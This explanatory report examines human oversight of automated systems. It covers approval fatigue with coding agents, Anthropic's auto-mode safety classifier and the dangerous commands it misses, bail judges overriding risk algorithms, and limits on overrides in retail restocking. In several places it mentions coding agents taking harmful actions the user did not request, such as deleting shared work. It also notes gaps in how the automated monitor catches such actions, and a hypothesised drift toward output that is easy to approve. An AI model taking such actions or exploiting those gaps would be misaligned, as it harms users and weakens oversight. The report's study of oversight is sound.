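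The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people were watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Turning off prompts also means that users have to interrupt an unwanted action instead of refusing it. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

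Independent data suggest that users pay more attention to the agent's results than to its individual actions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but they objected to the agent's work after about 46%, for example by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. They objected about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code as when they had written some themselves. These programmers were early adopters who were willing to be observed, so others may be less demanding.

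*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into agreeing a plan and dividing the task into small pieces beforehand, and into reading and testing the code afterwards. One said of serious projects, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration whose design didn't matter.

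Reviewing code after it is written works well because the programmer can change it before anyone uses it. Later review does not help with an action that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. People who switch off prompts and review the result carefully can still improve their work, but they give up the checks that prevent such accidents.

### An automated check replaces most prompts

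In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, skip this check, as do edits within the project, which the user can review and reverse later. The second model checks the rest, including most commands. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence its decision.

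The check runs a fast filter that flags anything doubtful, then a slower analysis of what the filter flagged. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous.

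| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted a less sensitive check in return for fewer interruptions, a milder version of the choice users make when they turn prompts off. The 17% figure represents about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

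Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

Five months later, on 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August unless the user had chosen another default. An update on 22 October extended this to most Claude apps on the same plans from the following week. Users can still choose manual approval.

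The coding-agent company Cursor introduced a similar feature for the same reason. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the company, say that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

In the August post, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. It also said that many users had changed their settings to get fewer prompts. It took the high approval rate as a sign that people were approving by reflex.

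The approval rate alone cannot show whether users are paying attention to prompts or approving them out of habit. If 99 prompts in 100 concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how often users approve dangerous commands.

Plans are a more informative comparison. Claude Code can describe what it will do before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans. They are evidently willing to stop and disagree when the question is worth their time. Users see a plan once, and it concerns their own goal. Changing it at that stage can save an hour of rewriting, whereas a routine command rarely has anything to improve.

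Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues much the same thing. They questioned the agent about its choices, asked for more detail and sometimes wrote the hardest part of the code themselves to show what they wanted. They did this kind of review voluntarily and found it useful.

Still, people usually reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so a rejection is little evidence that they would notice a dangerous command. An agent may also depart from a good plan, yet several of the developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Approving plans can therefore replace many small interruptions, but not a check on the actions themselves.

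### One dangerous command among many

To find out how well people check commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked with a coding agent in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

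The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many each caught that the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone (89.0%). The other 110 would still have gotten through.

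Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they caught only six, or about 5%. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. A second reviewer helps most by noticing things that the first one misses, which the testers rarely did here.

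The value of those six catches depends on how rare dangerous commands are. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and answering each prompt takes five seconds. With no automated check, reviewers as attentive as these testers would spend about 100 hours on prompts for each dangerous command they stopped. With the check already in place, they would spend about 2,400 hours for each one they stopped that the check had missed. That much time might be worth spending to prevent the loss of a hospital's records, but hardly to save an afternoon's work on a website.

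A reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands that the check allowed would raise the total caught from 937 to 995. The experiment shows that ordinary clicking adds almost nothing to this particular check, but careful human review might still help.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 or more prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

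Even early in the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue during the session therefore cannot be the main reason for the failures, and shorter sessions alone would not make the testers good reviewers. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

### How much weight the company's figures can bear

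Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product and benefits if people accept auto mode. According to the same post, business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Vorwerck says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and longer runs mean more use of the service. Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the test, although the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a small bias to explain.

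The testers may have done worse than people would in ordinary work. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and they had less reason than an owner to know what belonged where. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is therefore uncertain how badly people do in ordinary work.

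The test also used clearly dangerous commands. Real accidents are often less obvious, because whether an action such as deleting a folder is harmful depends on what the user meant. A user who knows what they intended has an advantage in such cases over a tester given somebody else's task. The check missed 11% of the planted commands and, in its earlier version, 17% of the real cases from Anthropic's log.

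Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded how harmful the actions were and how far the user had asked for them.

These flagged sessions were not a random sample, so the two percentages could mislead. For example, six in every 1,000 sessions might be harmful in both modes. If the safety system caught all six in each mode but flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones, although the risk per session is identical. People also choose when to use each mode. Someone may switch to manual approval before changing a live system because the work is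 dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse.

Independent evidence suggests that reviewers of AI-written code become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The code changes had not become smaller either, which might have explained the higher approval rate.

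However, the study counted approvals and comments, not the errors reviewers missed. Some reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver on time, and that companies should not treat it as evidence of trust.

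### Feeling careful and being careful

An approval prompt asks for a quick decision about a single command. People might do better with a finished piece of work and time to examine it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me*, using 12 interviews and a laboratory experiment.

The interviewees were students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. They described adjusting their effort to the stakes, the time available and how well the system had performed. Several kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content. One said that users know what result they want but don't care what commands the AI gives to get there.

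Some interviewees knew they were no longer checking, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, usually because something had gone visibly wrong. One started verifying again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on reviewers to say when they are tired, because the least attentive may be the last to notice that they have stopped checking.

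In the experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, and in the remaining two it contained one that the test did not detect. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

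Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Most of the failures happened despite some review, since participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 cases. But only 40 cases included a check relevant to what the task required, and only 35 produced evidence that could have revealed the error. In five of those 35, the participant had the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

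Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the error. In 34 of the 43 cases where it survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they found the error and 5.8 when they missed it. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

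Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. So feedback can help, but most approval prompts provide none. The work continues whether a user approves a harmless command or unknowingly approves a harmful one.

The 39% in this experiment cannot be compared directly with the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers because the two tasks are too different. The errors also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Dissanayake and colleagues note that short exercises with planted errors cannot represent work on a large program. Even so, the result suggests that removing the interruptions would not be enough to make people good reviewers, because these participants had time to look and still often missed the problem.

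### Does the design make reviewers worse?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame the way companies build agents. They cite Anthropic's March post on approval fatigue but do not discuss the August experiment. Their argument suggests a different reading of that experiment, that reviewers scored low more because of the prompts and working conditions they were given than because of any fixed limit of human ability.

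The argument is that users have to judge whether each action is safe while trying to get their own work done. To judge an action, they need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what might follow. The agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it and scatters it across different places. People make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and they do not easily switch to slow analysis when an unusual request arrives.

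The problem gets worse over months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the better an automated system becomes, the less practice its operators get at the skills they will need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this "irony of automation" to coding agents and summarize the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who no longer writes code gradually loses the ability to judge it, and a beginner may never acquire that ability.

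The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains its models, tired reviewers will reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The next model will produce more of it, and reviewers will look even less closely. This is a hypothesis, and the paper does not show that it has happened with approval prompts.

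Some of the proposed remedies are for developers and others are for employers. Developers could make agents ask for approval less often and at better moments, for example by batching related actions. They could also have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption their approval rests on before a serious action. Employers could require breaks, have staff practise without AI, and make sure that the person who approves the work doesn't also benefit from finishing it quickly. Breaks and rotations are more realistic for staff appointed as overseers than for a programmer working alone.

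Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for banks and other financial firms, along with records of how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the firm's policy specifies. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may adapt to whatever the employer measures.

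They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and because agents are changing too quickly for people to form stable habits. In reply to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they agree that these would help, but tired people do not read explanations either, and an explanation can be wrong or lead people to trust the system more than they should.

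Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence for the most awkward objection to their proposal, which is that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Anything that makes reviewers stop and think also interrupts them, and users turned the prompts off to avoid interruptions. A design that improves accuracy could therefore fail because users turn it off.

Mitchell and colleagues, like Anthropic, want automated checks to handle whatever needs no human judgment and people to focus on the decisions that do. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people can still review those decisions well once they no longer see the routine ones. Anthropic's figures cannot settle this, because the company compared its check with ordinary prompts and not with any of the redesigned forms of review. Mitchell and colleagues offer no test in which a redesigned review catches more than the automated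 check or adds much to it. A useful experiment would plant the same dangerous commands in single prompts, in batches and in occasional requests that the check has already flagged as doubtful.

### Where programmers still choose to check

Even enthusiastic users of auto mode still review some of the agent's actions manually. The Nuro engineer who disliked clicking "approve" returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and he reads each review before it goes out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of the platform engineering team set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," and he checks each action himself when the agent is working on live systems.

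These customers were hand-picked, but their choices match those of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who read shared code closely but let prototypes run. Both groups accepted the interruption when a mistake would affect somebody else or be hard to reverse. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Leaving the choice to the user works only if the user can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. An agent may turn a small request into a serious action, as in the incident when it misread an instruction and deleted work on a shared server. The risk also extends to other people. If the agent damages a shared database, colleagues and customers lose their data too, even though they had no say in whether anyone was reading the approval prompts.

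## Judges who override bail recommendations

American bail judges review algorithmic recommendations about defendants, who have no say in the review and may be jailed because of it. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or must wait in jail until trial. In many parts of the country, the decision takes between ten seconds and a few minutes, according to the legal scholar Crystal Yang. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge can ignore the score.

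In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how judges' freedom to override bail recommendations affects accuracy in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, earlier arrests and convictions, and whether the defendant is on probation. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16% of cases, and otherwise recommends release, often with regular check-ins. The judge's report also includes facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number, the details of the charge, and any warnings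 from court staff.

Judges can override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason, and they did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Out of every 100 defendants, judges overrode the algorithm to detain about ten and to release about nine.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. A released defendant may miss a court date or get arrested again, which the researchers call pretrial misconduct. A detained defendant can do neither, so nobody finds out whether the detention was necessary. If a judge detains a man with a low score because he has no telephone, the records show no misconduct whether the judge was right or wrong.

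Judges' decisions are hard to compare with an algorithm's because only the defendants whom judges release have a chance to reoffend or miss court. This is known as the selective labels problem. Judges detain some low-score defendants who worry them. If the judges chose well, the low-score defendants they released are safer than low-score defendants as a group. A simple comparison that treats the released defendants' behaviour as the algorithm's result would then make the algorithm look better than it is.

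Judges also differ in how many people they release, from just over 70% of defendants to more than 95%, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compare a judge who releases 85% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge makes a mistake in this comparison by choosing the wrong people to release, not by being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

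To estimate how that 85% would have behaved, the researchers use the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a shift. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of the low-score defendants than others. These invented figures show how that helps:

| | Low-score defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 12% |
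| Judge B | 90% | 13% |
| If a judge released them all (projected) | 100% | 14% |

The misconduct rate is higher for Judge B, who released some of the riskier people that Judge A would have detained. Extending the line to 100% gives a misconduct rate of 14% if the algorithm released everyone in the low-score group.

Suppose this group makes up 85% of all defendants. Judge C also releases 85%, but releases some with high scores and detains some with low ones. Of the people C releases, 17% get into trouble, so C's choices have added three percentage points of misconduct. The simple comparison would have used the defendants A and B released to put the algorithm's rate at about 12.5%, making C look worse than C was.

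Angelova and colleagues did this for all 62 judges and repeated it at many score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate. They then adjusted the results for luck, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by chance.

The method assumes that the line continues to 100%. This is reasonable because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If they had ignored the random assignment and assumed the best or worst about every detained defendant, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

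### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

The judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average, to about 16%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. The standard error for these shares is about six percentage points, too small to change the conclusion that most judges did worse.

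An estimated 69% of judges also had a higher rate of misconduct among the defendants they released than if they had chosen whom to release at random. This figure is much less certain because its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

The researchers estimate that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants missed court or were arrested again. If the city had released everybody, that number would have been about 15, but 17 more people in every 100 would have been at home before their trials.

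The forecasters in Zurich made an algorithm's estimates worse when they had no information beyond what the model used. Most bail judges also made things worse by overriding an algorithm's recommendations, even though they had information it didn't use. They never learned which of their detentions had been needless.

### What the better judges did differently

The better and weaker judges overrode recommendations at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the difference in performance probably came from how judges used the other facts. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people without a telephone or with an address in another state, although neither fact helps much to predict misconduct.

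The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Across all judges, the rate dropped 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

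In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave less weight to race when setting bail, and more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay. Court records fit these answers, showing that the better judges demanded money less often and required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems more often.

However, this evidence is weaker than the evidence that judges differ in skill. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences in skill are not just luck. But the estimates are too noisy to show how good any particular judge is. The researchers counted judges as "high-skill" if there was more than a 10% chance that they outperformed the algorithm, so that group probably includes some who did not. Many of the differences between the two groups are only about twice their standard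 errors, and the survey was small.

A career in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that clearly predicted performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers tested several characteristics, including experience, gender and party, so this result could have appeared by chance.

Better predictions may also be only part of the reason for the better results. If drug treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct among released defendants, even if the judge is no better at choosing whom to release. Ordering treatment or supervision would still be a useful contribution from a human reviewer, and a simple recommendation to release or detain doesn't include it.

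A court might want to keep the good overrides and prevent the bad ones, for example by limiting how often judges can override recommendations. But nobody can yet tell in advance which judges should be free to override them.

### Fear of blame

A judge may face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but rarely for detaining someone needlessly, because nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved. Not knowing what detained defendants would have done if released makes overrides hard to study, and it also gives judges a reason to detain people when in doubt.

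A recommendation can change a judge's bail decision by giving the judge someone to share the blame with. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea in Kentucky, where court staff could tell judges whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the risk calculation stayed the same. If recommendations only convey information, this one should not have affected judges' decisions, because they already had access to the risk level.

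Judges became more lenient. Before the law, they released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and the law raised this share by about 15 percentage points. Decisions about high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, barely changed.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which may explain part of the increase. Albright estimates that judges had previously used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this change, she finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. This is an increase of only about five or six percentage points, because judges had rarely been lenient with these defendants.

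Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

The results show that a recommendation can influence reviewers without giving them new information. They do not show directly that blame is the reason, because Albright did not measure what judges feared. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it easier to follow the recommendation, since they had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, treats a recommendation as a default and assumes that rejecting it has some drawback for the decision-maker,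 which would fit any of these motives.

Elections provide a more direct test of public pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The algorithm had not become more accurate before the vote, so the judges were probably responding to the election. Pretrial misconduct changed little, which suggests that the extra detentions did not prevent much of it. However, the comparison involved only 17 judges up for re-election and 38 who were not.

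Fear of blame could also explain why some judges become stricter after hearing about an unrelated violent crime. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that such a crime may draw attention to lenient judges and make release riskier for them. If so, some of the "low-skill" judges may predict misconduct well enough but worry more about the consequences of a mistake, and training them to predict better would do little good.

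A recommendation can therefore make a reviewer more lenient or harsher, depending on whether it favors release or detention. Kentucky's law encouraged judges to release people, while the recommendations before the elections gave judges a reason to detain them. The judges did not act as a fully independent check on the algorithm in either case.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The comparisons so far rely on natural experiments. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to compare a judge alone, a judge with an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. In a random half of hearings, the judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on it. The judge then either demanded cash bail or released the defendant on a "signature bond", which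 requires no deposit. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

The judge could err by releasing someone on a signature bond who then got arrested again, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happened with and without the algorithm.

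Both groups of hearings should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. Suppose 60 out of every 100 defendants in one group get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and only 57 do in the other. Judges must then have needlessly demanded cash bail from three more people per 100 in the second group than in the first.

When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision matched it 5.6 percentage points more often, but the share of mistakes did not measurably change. The judge still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

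The algorithm decided no case alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done. When a judge demanded cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation, they couldn't observe how the defendant would have behaved without it, so they calculated a range covering every possibility. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the algorithm, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The comparison of all mistakes together was inconclusive for the whole sample, but the algorithm did clearly worse for non-white defendants.

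The researchers also gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model, and its decisions were harsher than the judge's too. This is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable.

The trial's final results also show little benefit from giving judges the score. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that officials followed the recommendations somewhat more when they could see them. For example, among defendants with the second-highest score for new arrests, officials released 45% on a signature bond when they had the score and 58% when they didn't. Yet the rate of new arrests across all cases was 28% with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

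Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Cash bail also seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, which limits what better advice about bail could achieve.

The Wisconsin trial and the study of the mid-Atlantic city seem to disagree about whether judges or algorithms decide better, partly because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, then tested which chose better. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the algorithm's actual recommendations, which were harsher. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still make worse decisions if its designers set the cutoff too low. The Wisconsin score also appears to have predicted risk poorly, while the one in the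 mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct well.

### Goals other than preventing misconduct

Judges should arguably consider more than the risk of misconduct. A detained defendant can lose a job or leave children without a parent, and a judge who releases a slightly riskier defendant to prevent such harm has not necessarily made a mistake.

The objection is strongest when it concerns how many people to detain. In Dane County, the choice between judge and algorithm depends on how bad one thinks needless cash bail is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was clearly preferable for anyone who considers it at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. The algorithm was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

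It is a weaker defense of the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. The comparison also uses each judge's own release rate, so leniency alone doesn't lower a judge's accuracy on this measure. The judge and the algorithm can differ only in whom they release, and Angelova and colleagues tested several reasons why judges might sensibly choose differently.

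The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, which some judges might try to prevent even if it meant more missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were also similar for missed court dates alone, a measure that, unlike new arrests, doesn't depend on where the police patrol.

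Trading accuracy for racial fairness does not explain why some judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, and these tended to be the more accurate judges. The best judges improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Compassion for particular defendants is harder to rule out. The researchers found similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. They did not report separate results for parents or people with jobs. Still, compassion probably does not explain most of the overrides. It would not lead a judge to detain low-risk defendants because of someone else's violent crime, and these judges generally decided before speaking to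 the defendant.

### What defendants would prefer

None of these studies asked defendants whether they wanted a judge to review the algorithm's recommendation. Angelova and colleagues surveyed only judges, and the other researchers analysed decisions and their outcomes.

The closest evidence comes from *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey about using algorithms in bail decisions. People who had attended a bail hearing thought it less fair to use a defendant's juvenile record than people who had not. But those who attend hearings include relatives and others as well as judges, and the question was about what information an algorithm should use, not whether a person should check its output.

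Many defendants would presumably prefer whichever decision-maker was more likely to release them. In Dane County, that would usually have been the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, where judges overrode about as often to detain as to release, the answer would have depended on the defendant's score. Defendants with the highest score for new arrests had the most to gain from a judge's review, because the algorithm recommended detaining all of them.

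Defendants may also want someone to listen to them, as many of the property owners in the holiday-rental interviews did. The hearings in the mid-Atlantic city gave them little chance to be heard. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions before announcing the decision.

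## Limited override rights in vending and lending

An organisation that doesn't know which reviewers make good overrides can still limit the number of overrides and let each reviewer choose where to use them. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines.

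The retailer's algorithm sets how much of each product goes into each machine. Excess stock ties up money, and a shortage leaves customers with an empty slot. Workers may know things missing from the algorithm's data, for example that the office beside a machine will close for a week. But they may also act on a hunch and change a quantity that was already good.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three rules. Some workers had to accept the algorithm's quantities, some could override them freely, and the rest could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

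Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Under the two-product limit, inventory fell by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, with no measurable harm to sales.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to workers choosing better which products to override. To check this, they estimated the effect of the overrides themselves, because workers leave most products alone and averaging across all products dilutes that effect. Suppose free overrides lead workers to change 10% of products, and sales across all products fall by 1.19%. If the rule affects sales only through those changes, sales of the changed products must have fallen by about 12%. This is called a local average treatment effect, and comparing it across rules shows where workers chose better.

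The gains were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives and products whose sales were still growing. In a simulation, tailoring the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%.

### Applying the two-product limit

At each machine, the worker starts from the algorithm's quantity for every product and may lower at most two of those quantities. The limit applies to each machine separately, so the worker can compare all the products in a machine before choosing which quantities to lower.

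Suppose a worker would like to cut five products. The effects on profit in this invented example are unknown to the worker:

| Product | Reason for cutting it | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Iced coffee | A café has opened next door | +12 yuan |
| Milk | The nearby school is on holiday | +7 yuan |
| Cola | Yesterday was quiet | −4 yuan |
| Crisps | The worker dislikes the brand | −5 yuan |
| Water | The bottles are heavy to carry | −12 yuan |

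A worker who makes all five cuts loses 2 yuan. A worker limited to two cuts gains 19 yuan by choosing the coffee and the milk, but loses 17 by choosing the water and the crisps, which is worse than having no limit. The limit works only if workers have some idea which of their own reasons are good.

Reductions are risky partly because sales records can understate demand. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes decision-makers who order less than an automated system proposes after a product has sold out, and attributes this to "censorship bias", a failure to allow for demand that goes unrecorded once the shelf is empty. If a shop stocks eight cartons and sells all eight, twelve customers may have wanted one. Someone who assumes demand was eight will order too few and cause the next shortage. Vending workers could easily make the same mistake.

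An employer could instead give workers a monthly allowance of overrides, but this would be harder to use well. A reviewer with an allowance has to guess what later cases will bring, whereas the vending worker can see every product at once. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models people who have a limited number of overrides and use one only when the expected gain is above a threshold. Suppose a reviewer has one override left, and each case offers a gain anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability. On the last case, the reviewer should use it for any gain, which will average 5. With two cases left, the reviewer should therefore use it only for a gain above 5. With three left, the threshold is 6.25.

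### Merchants who heard about new car parts

An earlier experiment at an American car-parts retailer suggests why human judgment is most useful for products with growing sales. The company's program used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag poorly performing products for removal from particular stores. The merchants who chose the stock overruled it more than half the time and kept the products.

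According to George Mason University, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the merchants were right. The researchers randomly selected stores where the company would follow the merchants' overrides for 12 months and others where it would ignore them. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, but the vast majority of car parts were mature or in decline.

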